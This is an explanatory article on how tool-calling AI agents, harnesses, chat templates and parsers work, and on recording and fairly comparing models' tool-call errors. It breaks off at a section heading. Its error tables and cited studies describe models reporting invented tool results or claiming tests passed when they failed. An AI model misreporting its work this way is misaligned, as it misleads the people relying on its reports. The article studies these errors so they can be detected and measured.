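# Why AI models make different errors as tool-calling agents, and how to compare them fairly

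## How a tool-calling agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file, run a test or look up a price by itself. A tool-calling agent is a language model connected to software that can do these things. The model writes a request to use a tool, the software carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next, and the model continues from there. People use such agents to change code, search the web, answer customers or fill in forms.

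The harness, which many authors call a "scaffold", is the software around the model. It presents the tools, runs the calls, returns the results and controls when to retry or stop. *A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses* (Grootendorst, 2026) separates the model's weights from everything that writes the prompts, executes the tools, stores the session and enforces limits. The model and harness together make the agent, so the same model in a different harness is a different agent. Well-known harnesses for programming include Claude Code, which Anthropic builds for its Claude models, OpenAI's Codex CLI, and the open-source Pi and OpenCode, which work with models from many developers.

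The word "model" can refer to a family or a release. A family is one developer's line of models, such as Claude or DeepSeek. A release is a single version within a family, such as Claude Opus 4.8 or DeepSeek V3.1. The difference matters because the way a family writes its tool calls can change from one release to the next.

### One file edit from start to end

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to add tax to the total on an invoice. The agent runs in a harness called Pi, whose edit tool replaces exact passages of text in a file.

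The harness first builds a prompt containing the request, some general instructions, and a schema for each tool, which gives the tool's name, description, arguments, and argument types. Most schemas use JSON, a plain-text notation for labelled fields and lists. The schema of the edit tool asks for a `path`, which is a string, and for `edits`, which is a list of objects with two strings each, `oldText` and `newText`. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never receives the code behind a tool, so the schema is the only information it has about how to use the tool.

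A chat template then turns the structured prompt into one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, with markers to show where each message starts and ends. Even models built on the same base model can use different markers. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, and warns that the wrong markers would make either model drastically worse. Users of a commercial model can't see much of this process. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex CLI sends its tools, instructions and conversation as separate fields to OpenAI's server, which arranges them into the prompt.

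Now the model generates its response. The harness needs to end up with arguments like these:

```json
{
  "path": "shop/invoice.py",
  "edits": [
    {
      "oldText": "total = price * quantity",
      "newText": "total = price * quantity * (1 + tax_rate)"
    }
  ]
}
```

What the model emits is a stretch of marked-up text in a format that it learned in training. Anthropic does not publish the format of its Claude models, but Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, pieced together a likely version. With the markers put into words, the invoice edit would look roughly like this:

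```
«start of tool calls»
«call the tool "edit"»
«parameter "path"» shop/invoice.py «end of parameter»
«parameter "edits"»
[{"oldText": "total = price * quantity",
  "newText": "total = price * quantity * (1 + tax_rate)"}]
«end of parameter»
«end of call»
«end of tool calls»
```

The path appears there as plain text, while the list of edits is JSON inside a parameter, so the model has to write one notation inside another when an argument is nested. Other models write calls differently. Red Hat shows three formats: a JSON object between two tags, bare JSON that labels the arguments `parameters`, and a single line that resembles a function call in a programming language. Some tools, such as the custom tools in OpenAI's *Function calling*, take free-form text instead of JSON arguments.

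A parser has to find the call in this text and convert it into a tool name and a set of arguments. In 2024 developers did part of this work by hand. Anthropic's *Legacy tool use* told them to stop generation at the closing marker, extract the call from the text and run it themselves, and warned that this older format did not suit Claude 3. Today the company behind a commercial model usually parses the model's calls on its own servers. Anyone who runs a downloadable model must choose the parser, and the right choice often depends on the model's release. vLLM's *Tool Calling*, the manual of an open-source program for serving models, assigns one parser to GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 and another to GLM-4.7. NVIDIA's *Tool Call Parsing (Dynamo)* lists separate parsers for DeepSeek V3, V3.1, V3.2 and V4. A mismatch may not raise an error. According to Red Hat, a parser written for the label `arguments`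 can pass on empty values if the call uses `parameters` instead, and the tool then runs with those values.

If the parser delivers a call, the harness checks it against the schema. If the call lacks a required field, contains a forbidden one or is invalid JSON, the harness rejects it and leaves the file unchanged. (Ronacher found that recent Claude releases add invented fields to calls to Pi's edit tool, while older ones did not.) If the call matches the schema, the harness opens the file, searches for the old text and replaces it with the new text. The edit can still fail, for instance because the model reproduced a line incorrectly and the old text doesn't appear in the file. A schema check can't catch this kind of content error.

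The harness returns the outcome of each call to the model, whether the call succeeded or failed. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a format that contains the call's identifier, a text such as the tool's output or an error message, and a flag that marks errors. After an error about a missing parameter, Claude typically makes two or three corrected attempts before it gives up. A rejected call therefore uses extra time and tokens, but the model may still complete the task.

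In the agent loop, the harness appends the call and its result to the conversation history and queries the model again, as Hugging Face's *Tool use* shows. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a typical repair. The model runs the tests, and three fail. It reads two files, edits one of them, and runs the tests again. The loop ends when the model responds with text and no tool call.

Bigger tasks take dozens of calls, and Bolin says they could take hundreds, so a small error rate per call can make at least one error in a task likely. If each call has an independent 2% chance of being rejected, the chance of at least one rejection in 50 calls is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

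### Asking for a valid call, or forcing one

In the loop above, the developer asks for a valid call by putting the schema in the prompt, but nothing forces the model to produce one. The harness checks the call only after the model has written it. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking tool that needs a whole number of passengers. The model may supply the word "two", or the digit 2 in quotation marks, which a computer treats as text.

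Strict decoding steps in earlier, while the model is still generating. A model writes one token at a time, and for each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The server compiles the tool schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what may come next, and before each choice it strikes out all tokens that would break the rules. If *A* is the set of tokens still allowed and *p*(*t*) the model's own probability for token *t*, then the server draws from

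*p′*(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / Σ*ₛ*∈*A* *p*(*s*) for *t* in *A*, and *p′*(*t*) = 0 for every other token.

In the invoice edit, once the model finishes the string for `newText`, the object has to close because the schema allows no third field. A comma would open another field, so its probability is set to zero, no matter how high a probability the model gave it.

The guarantee covers only the form of a call. vLLM's manual promises a call that a parser can read, "not a high-quality one", and the path may still point to the wrong file. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists three exceptions even to the guarantee of form: the model may refuse the request, the response may hit its length limit halfway through a call, and the capitalization of a value from a fixed list may differ from the schema. The grammar also cannot express some ordinary requirements, such as a minimum for a number or a maximum length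 for a string, and Anthropic accepts at most 20 strict tools per request. A careful developer therefore keeps the harness's check, although *Strict tool use* says that developers no longer need to validate and retry.

Developers can also easily believe that strict decoding is on when it is off. vLLM always applies the constraint when the developer requires a tool call. But an agent must be able to finish without calling a tool, so it needs the automatic mode, where vLLM applies the constraint only if at least one tool definition enables it and the parser supports it. Otherwise vLLM extracts whatever it can from free text. OpenAI also offers strict decoding for schemas that keep to a supported subset of JSON Schema, but the Codex CLI tool definitions that Bolin printed in January 2026 turn it off. This one setting can therefore cause the same model with the same tools to produce rejected calls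 in one harness and hardly any in another.

### The parts of a harness that can change a score

*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a harness into six interfaces: one turns raw feedback into something the model can use, one assembles the context, one controls retries and stopping, one converts the model's proposals into actions, one updates memory, and one enforces permissions and budgets. A tester comparing models can treat these interfaces as settings to look up and record.

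The tool set is the most visible of these. Claude Code has separate tools for reading, editing and searching files. In Bolin's example from Codex CLI, the model reads a file by sending the command `cat README.md` to a general shell tool. These two ways of reading a file require different calls, and a model may be reliable at only one of them.

Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can read and write in one query, combined. A long run fills the window, so the harness has to shorten the conversation history, which developers call compaction. Claude Code replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic cautions that specific instructions from early in the conversation may get lost. Codex CLI compacts automatically once the history passes a threshold. If the programmer said at the start not to change the tests, and the summary leaves this out, a later change to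 the tests will look like the model ignoring its instructions.

Two limits cause failures that are easy to blame on the model. The output limit caps the tokens in a single response, so if a model tries to rewrite a long file in one call, the call may be cut off and impossible to parse. The command timeout caps how long a command may run. Codex CLI lets the model request more time through an argument of the shell tool. In a harness with a fixed two-minute timeout, a test suite that needs three minutes will always fail, even if the model's edit is correct.

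The retry rule determines what the harness does after a bad response, such as sending back an error, silently repairing the call or ending the run. Zhang and colleagues found that Codex CLI retries when an action's JSON is malformed, that OpenCode has no comparable fallback, and that a fourth harness, DeepAgents, adds a final pass to wrap up the work.

Most harnesses stop when a response contains no tool call, so a model that writes "I will now edit the file" but leaves out the call ends its own run. Developers can also limit the number of turns or the money spent. Anthropic's development kit sets neither limit by default. A cap of two tool-using turns would have ended the test repair described above before the edit. The kit labels a normal ending `success`, but this only means that the loop finished on its own, and the agent's work may still be wrong.

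### Why the score belongs to the pairing

Imagine two models, A and B, and 100 repair tasks. One harness has a flat edit tool, which takes the path, the old text and the new text as three plain arguments. The other harness is identical except that its edit tool takes the nested list from the invoice example. The invented results, in tasks solved, are these:

| | Flat edit tool | Nested edit tool | Average |
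|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72 | 55 | 63.5 |
| Model B | 64 | 63 | 63.5 |

Model A leads by eight tasks with the flat tool, and model B leads by eight with the nested tool. A tester who used only one of these tools would count correctly but would be wrong to conclude that one model is better at repairing code.

Suppose we find in the logs that A had the right repair in all 17 tasks it lost, but kept adding a field that the harness rejected. Then 55 understates A's skill at repair. But 72 may not be A's true score either, because the flat tool may happen to suit A. Each score measures a model in a particular harness. Zhang and colleagues write the agent as *H*ₕ[*M*ₘ], meaning harness *h* applied to model *m*, and the benchmark score reflects the joint behaviour of the two. In their tests, two real models swapped ranks between Codex CLI and OpenCode.

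Filling in an unfamiliar schema is a skill, and anyone who works with the nested tool needs a model that has it. It is therefore partly fair to count A's failure against it when the schema is clearly stated. But a single score mixes that skill with the skill of repairing code. The harness also contributed to A's loss, since strict decoding would have kept the extra field out.

A failed call may come from the model's training, the chat template, the parser, a limit in the harness or a poor match between model and schema. The cause affects what we can conclude about the model. If the wrong parser garbled the call, we can conclude nothing about the model. If the call contains an extra field that disappears under strict decoding, we can conclude that this release tends to depart from this schema when decoding is unconstrained. We can extend that claim to the release in general only if it invents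 fields under many schemas and in many harnesses, and even then the claim does not cover the rest of the model family.

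## Recording a model's tool-call errors and sorting them

Nobody can work out from a final score which call went wrong, so a tester who wants to find causes needs a record of every call. Six entries cover most needs: the raw text that the model wrote, the call that the parser extracted from it, the result of the schema check, the error text that the harness sent back, the model's next action and, at the end of the run, the reason for stopping. For the invoice edit, with an invented field called `reason`, the record might look like this:

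```
raw output       the model's text, character for character
parsed call      edit: path = "shop/invoice.py",
                 edits = [{oldText, newText, reason}]
schema check     rejected
error returned   edits[0]: unknown field "reason"
next action      same edit without "reason", accepted
end of run       model answered without calling a tool
```

The raw text is the most important entry to record, because the other entries depend on the parser. In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) stored every response from the models they tested. When they ran Qwen3.6-27B's stored responses through an older version of their parser, the parser failed on 319 of 394. A tester who used that parser and kept no raw text would have blamed the model for the 81% failure rate.

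Incomplete records also limit what a tester can check later. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, rescored 33,583 runs on simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools, but for 12,673 of them only the final answer and the number of steps remained. Of 1,040 runs that could be scored both ways, 49.4% passed when only the answer was checked, and 41.5% passed when the calls were checked too. Some of the answers that looked correct came from wrong calls or from no call at all.

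If the agent changes something outside the conversation, a separate record is needed alongside the transcript. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also keeps each simulated service's request log and a snapshot of the files after the run. Evaluators can then check a model's statement that it sent an email against the mail service's log.

### Eight classes of error

*ToolScan*, a benchmark for describing tool errors, sorts them into seven patterns, and other researchers use four to eight classes. The classes below cover most of the errors they describe, with the invoice edit as the example.

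| Class | Example | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable call | The JSON lacks its closing brace | Raw output, but no parsed call |
| Wrong or invented tool | The model calls `replace_text`, which the harness doesn't have | Tool name in the parsed call |
| Missing or extra argument | The edit has a third field, `reason` | Schema check |
| Valid call with wrong values | The edit goes to `shop/receipt.py` | Arguments, compared with the task |
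| Needed call skipped | The model prints the corrected line and never edits the file | No call where the task needs one |
| Result ignored or invented | A test fails, and the model reports that all tests passed | Tool output, compared with the final message |
| Same call repeated | The model sends an identical edit six times after the same error | Successive calls |
| Stopping too early | The file computes the total in three places, and the model changes one | Reason for stopping, compared with the task |

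A harness can reject an unreadable call, an unknown tool or invalid arguments without any information about the task. The remaining classes of error usually produce no error message, so a model with a low rejection rate can still make many mistakes.

A real run often falls into several error classes at once. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, describes a run in which Granite 4 Small, an IBM model, left out the closing brace in a call to create a folder. The harness returned an error saying it had found no valid JSON. The model made 19 more attempts, in which it repeated the call unchanged, changed how characters were escaped and at one point switched to the wrong tool. It never added the brace and eventually ran out of turns. A tester can record every class in such a run or only one. Gurram applies a fixed list of rules and records the first match, so a run with both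 an invented result and a bad argument is recorded only as an invented result. The order of the rules has to be the same for every model.

The labelling method can also favour one model over another. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) first used a rule that searched the final answer for the exact value returned by the tool. Claude Haiku 4.5 used its tools correctly in 68.9% of tasks under that rule, and Qwen3.5-9B in 70.4%. Soni then added two language models as judges, which could recognise paraphrases, and took the majority label. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose to 76.5% and Qwen3.5-9B fell slightly to 70.0%, which put Claude Haiku 4.5 ahead.

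Judges also miss errors. In Claw-Eval, a judge that read the whole transcript and the grading code missed 12 of 27 safety violations that simple rules had caught. It missed the same 12 after Ye and colleagues gave it the service logs. A written rule is therefore better for any error that can be stated as one, and judges are useful for assessing wording.

### Which errors run in families

ToolFailBench is the cleanest comparison by class, because Soni gave 19 models the same 1,000 tasks, prompts and tool schemas. In 750 tasks the model needs a tool, and the simulated tool returns a value that contradicts what the model probably remembers, such as a different share price. The answer then reveals whether the model used the tool's output. The other 250 tasks offer the same tools but need none. Eight of the models did as follows, in percent:

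| Model | Tool used correctly | Call skipped | Result ignored | Result invented | Needless call (250 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3 | 19.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0 | 18.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3 | 28.5 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
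| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 98.4 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3.6-27B have the same score but make different errors. Claude ignored the tool's output in about 33 of the 750 tasks and Qwen in about five, but Qwen skipped more tool calls than Claude did.

Skipping a needed call is common to all 19 models, and it is the most frequent error in all but the two Llama 3.1 models. It doesn't look like a family trait. Within the Qwen family alone the rate runs from 12.1% to 28.5%, which is nearly the whole range of the field. Needless calls are another matter: the two Llama 3.1 models make them most of the time, and none of the other 17 models exceeds 1.6%. Size doesn't explain this, since Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B are about equally large. Still, the Llama evidence comes from two sizes of one generation, so it supports a claim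 about Llama 3.1 and hardly one about every Llama model. (Soni left three further runs out of the ranking, in part because software faults may have caused their errors.)

Each ToolFailBench task is a single question. Roig looked at longer work by reading 900 runs by hand, 30 for each of three models in each of ten scenarios. The models had 29 tools, could make one call per turn and had 20 turns. Grouped by kind of task, the successes of two of them were:

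| Task | Granite 4 Small | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Create files and folders | 58 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Copy given lines from a long text | 48 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
| Compute figures from data files | 3 of 90 | 80 of 90 |
| Query a database | 37 of 90 | 64 of 90 |

Most of the gap comes from the data files. Both models had a tool for running Python, but Granite usually read the file and estimated the totals instead of calculating them with Python. This is a skipped call with large consequences. Granite also tended to guess the names of database tables before looking them up.

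On one database scenario the models did almost equally well, with 19 and 20 successes out of 30. That database contained irrelevant tables, and both models made the error of multiplying by a price from one of them. In another scenario, DeepSeek sometimes couldn't find the company named in the question and used one with a similar name instead. In Roig's larger set of runs, a hint to inspect the database first and to count a missing company as zero raised DeepSeek's success rate from 53% to 87.5%.

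The third model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, often began well and then produced malformed calls, made-up column names and long error loops. Roig concludes that DeepSeek's lead comes from correcting its errors more than from avoiding them. That is plausible, but it rests on one reader's impression rather than a count of each model's recoveries. Some of Granite's rejected calls broke a one-call-per-turn rule that many harnesses don't have.

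Across more models, the common failures are again ones that a schema check doesn't catch. Ye and colleagues took 648 model-task pairs in which all three attempts failed, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro assign each pair to one of eight causes. The most frequent was acting on an assumption without reading the available data (21.9%). Wrong argument values accounted for 17.6%, stopping too early for 14.2%, failing to get past a tool error for 8.2%, and the wrong tool for only 2.5%. Ye and colleagues don't break these shares down by model. Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) found a similar pattern in *ToolRobustBench*. They disturbed different stages of a call for seven models, and disturbing the tool's output harmed performance most.

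Rates of invented results vary far more between models, though the harness strongly affects them. In one of Gurram's tests, GPT-4o never reported a tool result without making a call, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in at least 38.5% of runs and Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B in at least 42.5%. But the harness ended a run whenever a response contained a final answer, even if the same response also contained a call. Of the 469 runs of commercial models without an executed call, 462 ended this way. Qwen2.5-14B made calls in 61% of runs in this harness, and in 93.5% when it could use native function calling.

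### Rates per call, per run and after recovery

The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison between models. In the ToolFailBench table, GPT-5.4-Mini ignored tool results in 5.5% of all tasks that need a tool, and Qwen2.5-7B did so in 5.1%. But Qwen skipped more calls, so it had fewer results to ignore. Among only the tasks in which the model called the tool, the rates are 6.4% for GPT-5.4-Mini and 7.1% for Qwen. Both gaps are too small to mean much.

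For rejected calls, a tester needs three rates: the share of calls that the harness rejects, the share of runs with at least one rejection, and the share of runs in which the model never gets past one. Claw-Eval supplies the first. Ye and colleagues ran 14 models in one harness with no prompts or retry rules for particular models, and it rejected 3.3% of their calls. They list the six lowest rates, which stand here beside each model's success on the benchmark's general office tasks:

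| Model | Calls rejected | Tasks solved in all three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 55.9% |
| GLM 5 Turbo | 1.3% | 57.1% |
| MiMo V2 Pro | 1.4% | 57.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.5% | 42.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.1% | 70.8% |

If all 14 models made the same number of calls, the other eight would average about 4.7%. A model with a low rate can still be a weak agent. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 had fewer calls rejected than Claude Opus 4.6 but solved far fewer tasks.

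The rate per run is higher for longer runs, as in the earlier example of 50 calls. If 3.3% of calls are rejected and calls are independent, about 74% of 40-call runs have at least one rejection (1 − 0.967⁴⁰).

How much this costs depends on recovery. Let *q* be the chance that the harness rejects a call, *r* the chance that the model then corrects it and carries on as if nothing had happened, and *n* the number of calls the task needs. If a rejection that the model can't correct ruins the run, the share of runs that survive is

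(1 − *q*(1 − *r*))*ⁿ*.

Suppose the model would solve 60% of tasks if the harness never rejected anything. With *q* = 3.3% and *n* = 40:

| Recovery rate *r* | Runs that survive | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26% | 16% |
| 50% | 51% | 31% |
| 90% | 88% | 53% |
| 99% | 99% | 59% |

So the same rejection rate can lead to a loss of 44 points or of one. Comparing models by rejection rate alone can also be misleading. A model that has 1% of its calls rejected and never recovers gets through 67% of 40-call runs. A model that has 5% rejected but recovers from 90% of those rejections gets through 82%, although its log looks much worse.

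Some harnesses make the recovery rate zero because they end the run at the first error. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built the harness for *The Tool Decathlon*, a benchmark also called Toolathlon, on an OpenAI development kit that by default ended a run when the model called a non-existent tool or a tool returned an error. They changed it to pass the error back to the model, then tested 17 models on 108 tasks across 32 applications such as email, spreadsheets and online shops.

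Every model caused errors while tools were running, for instance by asking for something that didn't exist. Across models, Li and colleagues found no significant correlation between how often these errors occurred and overall success, and they suggest that models can learn how a tool works from error messages. Calls to invented tools seemed to matter more, and the leading models made few of them. When runs of the same model were compared, however, most models succeeded less often in runs with tool errors than in runs without them, and GPT-5 showed the largest drop.

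These findings are compatible. Hard tasks take more calls, which gives a model more chances to make errors, and they also fail more often, so errors would correlate with failure even if they didn't cause it. Across models, giving up early keeps the error count down. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 8.3 turns and solved 3.7% of tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 20.2 turns and solved 38.6%. To measure how much errors reduce a model's success rate, a tester should compare runs of the same model on the same task.

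The formula's assumption that calls are independent also needs checking, because Granite's missing brace spoiled 20 calls in a single run. If an average of 3.3% of calls are rejected across 30 runs of 40 calls each, the rejections could all fall in one run, or every run could have at least one. A tester should therefore count the affected runs directly and use the formula only as a rough guide.

Each model's recoveries should be counted separately, because recovering from a fault is a different skill from making a well-formed call. On one of the line-copying scenarios, Granite recovered from a bad call in two of Roig's runs and failed to recover in six. Ye and colleagues tested a related skill by making simulated services fail or respond slowly. With a 60% chance of a fault on each service call, the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 solved in all three attempts fell from 70.8% to 56.5%.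 Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the lowest rejection rate, lost nearly twice as much as GLM 5 Turbo.

### Wrong values that spread

A rejected call produces an error message, but a call with the right form and a wrong value returns a normal-looking result, which the model then builds on. Gurram measured the effect of such errors by running the same tasks twice with each of seven models. In one run, the harness secretly replaced an argument of the first call with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester instead of London.

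The share of failed runs rose from 52.4% to 74.5% after the swap. Of the 516 pairs in which the untouched run succeeded, the altered run failed in 286, and in 157 of those the model never repeated the call with the right value. Gemini 2.0 Flash's failure rate barely changed, from 94.9% to 95.4%, because it had executed no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, so there was almost nothing to corrupt.

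Noorain and colleagues followed such errors along a chain. In their tasks, each tool turns one number into another by a hidden formula, and the model has to choose the next tool by whether the number is even or odd. They scored every step twice, once after a correct history that they supplied and once in the model's own run. If *p* is the accuracy with the correct history and *g* the accuracy in the model's own run, the loss from earlier mistakes is

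*L* = 1 − *g*/*p*.

For Llama-3.1-8B in chains of six calls, *p* was 0.572 and *g* was 0.179, so *L* was about 69%. Allam-2-7B, another small model, lost 68%. The larger Llama-3.3-70B lost 19%, and Qwen3.6-27B made no errors in its own runs, so the steep losses occurred in the small models, which already struggled with single steps.

Part of the loss comes from the scoring. Noorain and colleagues compared each call with one fixed sequence of correct numbers. After a wrong step, a model can't return to that sequence except by luck, because it doesn't know the hidden formulas. None of 580 wrong steps was followed by a correct one, but a model that often noticed its mistakes would have produced the same result.

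They then rescored the stored responses and gave credit for any call that followed correctly from the number the model had. On this measure, an earlier mistake reduced accuracy by about 15% for Llama-3.1-8B and 32% for Allam-2-7B, with wide margins of error. A tester who marks every later call against the original answer key counts one mistake many times. It is better to mark the first wrong value and judge later calls by the information the model had when it made them.

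## Ruling out faults in the software between the model and the harness

The error classes above describe a model only if its output reached the harness intact. The serving path between the model and the harness consists of the server that runs the model, with its chat template and parser, and any gateway or client library that carries requests and responses. A fault there can erase a correct call, and the harness's log then looks as if the model never made one.

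Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, deliberately produced an extreme case. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small programming model, 100 simple tasks from the function-calling benchmark BFCL. With the usual template and parser for the Qwen2.5 family, the model scored 0.00. With a template and parser written for Qwen2.5-Coder, the same weights scored 0.96. The failing run produced no error messages, but Wang and Sang recovered 97 calls that matched the schema from its stored text, and 92 of them passed the benchmark's check.

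A score of zero at least makes people suspicious. Many faults only lower the score partway, and a reader can easily mistake the drop for a weakness of the model.

### Chat template

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces a template fault in Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. On Moonshot's own servers, a set of 4,000 test requests led to 1,286 tool calls, all valid. On vLLM, the same test gave 218 valid calls.

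Two of the three causes were errors in the prompt. A correct Kimi prompt ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. vLLM left the marker out because Kimi's template didn't declare the relevant setting by name, and vLLM drops undeclared settings for security. Without the marker, the model often continued the conversation in plain text. The other prompt error occurred when an earlier message contained a tool call and no text. vLLM converted the empty text into a list, and the template printed the list, including its brackets, into the prompt.

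In the log, such a fault shows up as responses that end normally without a call. The harness's messages look correct because the damage happens after they are sent. The developer who investigated Kimi found the fault by building the prompt by hand and sending it to a lower-level endpoint that accepts plain text, which made most of the failures disappear.

The same serving software can lower one model's score and leave another's unchanged. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open-weight models without tools on several serving engines, using the same weights and settings. One engine, Ollama, added a hidden token to the start of the prompt. Removing it raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on school mathematics by 8.3 points but didn't change the score of Qwen3 4B, whose template has no such token. Ollama also penalised repeated tokens by default, which lowered a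 small DeepSeek reasoning model's score by 11.7 points. Such a penalty could plausibly cause errors with an edit tool too, because the model has to copy the old text exactly.

A template can stop a request before the model runs. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, found that Ollama rejected every request with tools for Phi-3 and Gemma-3 because a flag in the models' templates marked them as unable to use tools. After its retries failed, the harness wrote a generic error sentence into the transcript as if it came from the model. Counting calls per turn would have given both models a score of 0%. When Tang and Zheng described the tools in the prompt text instead, every turn that Gemma-3-4B produced was a valid call.

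Template faults mostly affect open-weight models, because anyone who serves one has to fit its template to an engine. New releases are affected most. The research organisation Epoch AI found that providers were noticeably worse at serving GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than the established Qwen3.

### Tool-call parser

If the parser doesn't recognise a call, the call stays in the response as ordinary text, and the field for structured calls is empty. Wilson (2026), in *Your model isn't bad at tool calling. Your serving stack is*, describes voice agents that read such calls aloud to the customer. A single request with one tool and a question that needs it is enough to check for this fault. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that in over 200 queries, neither the structured field nor the text contained a call, so the parser hadn't missed any.

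Testing one component at a time can miss the fault. Wang and Sang tried all four combinations of template and parser on 200 BFCL requests. Replacing only the template or only the parser recovered no calls, but replacing both recovered 196.

They also ran two lines of the Qwen2.5 family through the same unsuitable parser and template, with 100 programming tasks for each size:

| Model size (billion parameters) | Coder: calls parsed | Coder: unparsed text that looks like a call | Instruct: calls parsed |
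|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| 7 | 0 | 21 | 63 |
| 14 | 0 | 36 | 77 |
| 32 | 0 | 80 | 88 |

The setup worked for the larger Instruct models but lost every call from the Coder models. Larger Coder models made more calls, so the fault hid more calls from the tester as model size increased. The third column is approximate because it comes from a text-matching rule, and about one in ten matches was wrong.

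Other parser faults remove only some calls. Kimi K2's format names a call `functions.search:2`, and when the model wrote `search:2`, vLLM's parser crashed and lost the call. Red Hat warns of parsers that keep only the first of several calls, and of parsers that take arguments from the model's reasoning. Reasoning models need one parser to separate the reasoning and another to extract the call, which adds a point of failure.

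NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* (2026) separates faults of this kind from the models' own errors. Dynamo is NVIDIA's software for serving models. The probe sent each model between 36 and 48 requests, and NVIDIA assigned every failure either to Dynamo, which includes parser faults and timeouts, or to other causes, chiefly the model's behaviour. It compared the 1.2.0 release with the development version of June 2026:

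| Model | 1.2.0: failures | From Dynamo | Other | Newer version: failures | From Dynamo | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 22 of 36 | 21 | 1 | 2 of 36 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 14 of 48 | 2 | 12 | 14 of 48 | 2 | 12 |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 8 of 46 | 2 | 6 | 4 of 46 | 2 | 2 |
| GLM 5.1 | 4 of 48 | 4 | 0 | 3 of 48 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 of 48 | 2 | 0 | 2 of 46 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 1 of 48 | 1 | 0 | 0 of 46 | 0 | 0 |
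| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 of 46 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 46 | 0 | 0 |

Kimi K2.6 failed 61% of its requests on the 1.2.0 release but 6% on the newer version, while GPT-OSS failed 29% on both. A tester using the older release would have wrongly ranked Kimi below GPT-OSS. Most of Kimi's lost calls had ended up in its reasoning text. GPT-OSS made one call when the prompt asked for several, or answered a calculation without using the tool.

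In several of the remaining Dynamo faults, the parser cuts or alters argument text that resembles a marker. An agent that edits chat templates would run into this often. The probe is small, one scenario can count twice because NVIDIA tested it with and without streaming, and NVIDIA was judging its own product. Still, NVIDIA attributed 32 of the 51 failures on the older release to the serving software.

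### Translation between interfaces and lost reasoning

A harness written for one vendor's interface often reaches another vendor's model through a gateway that translates the requests. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, tested 18 providers of open-weight models in late 2025. On average, 12.2 providers offered a given model through an OpenAI-style interface and only 3.6 through an Anthropic-style one. A harness that needs the Anthropic style can therefore reach these models directly through fewer providers.

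Software that translates requests between the harness and the model can drop a setting without reporting an error. When Epoch AI reached GPT-OSS 120B on Amazon Bedrock through the routing service OpenRouter, the setting for reasoning effort didn't arrive, and the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. Translation can also raise costs by interfering with caching. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) cites a test in which Claude Code got almost none of its input from a gateway's cache, while other harnesses got 56% to 85% of theirs. The harness's log shows the request only as it was sent, so the evidence of these faults is indirect, such as identical scores at different settings or a cached-token count near zero.

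The loss can be large. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax reports that its model's score on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, differs by 23 points between MiniMax's own interface and the standard Chat Completions interface. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3% on a programming benchmark from using its newer interface.

Part of such a gap may come from lost reasoning. A reasoning model works through a problem before it makes a call, and some models need this text back along with the tool's result. If the harness or a gateway drops it, the model receives its earlier call without the reasons for it, and may plan again from the start or repeat a call. The log then shows calls and results with no reasoning between them. Moonshot AI says in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that many odd scores for its Kimi K2 Thinking model came from wrong sampling settings. The company's interface now enforces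 the right settings and checks that clients return the earlier reasoning.

### Output cap, precision and outages

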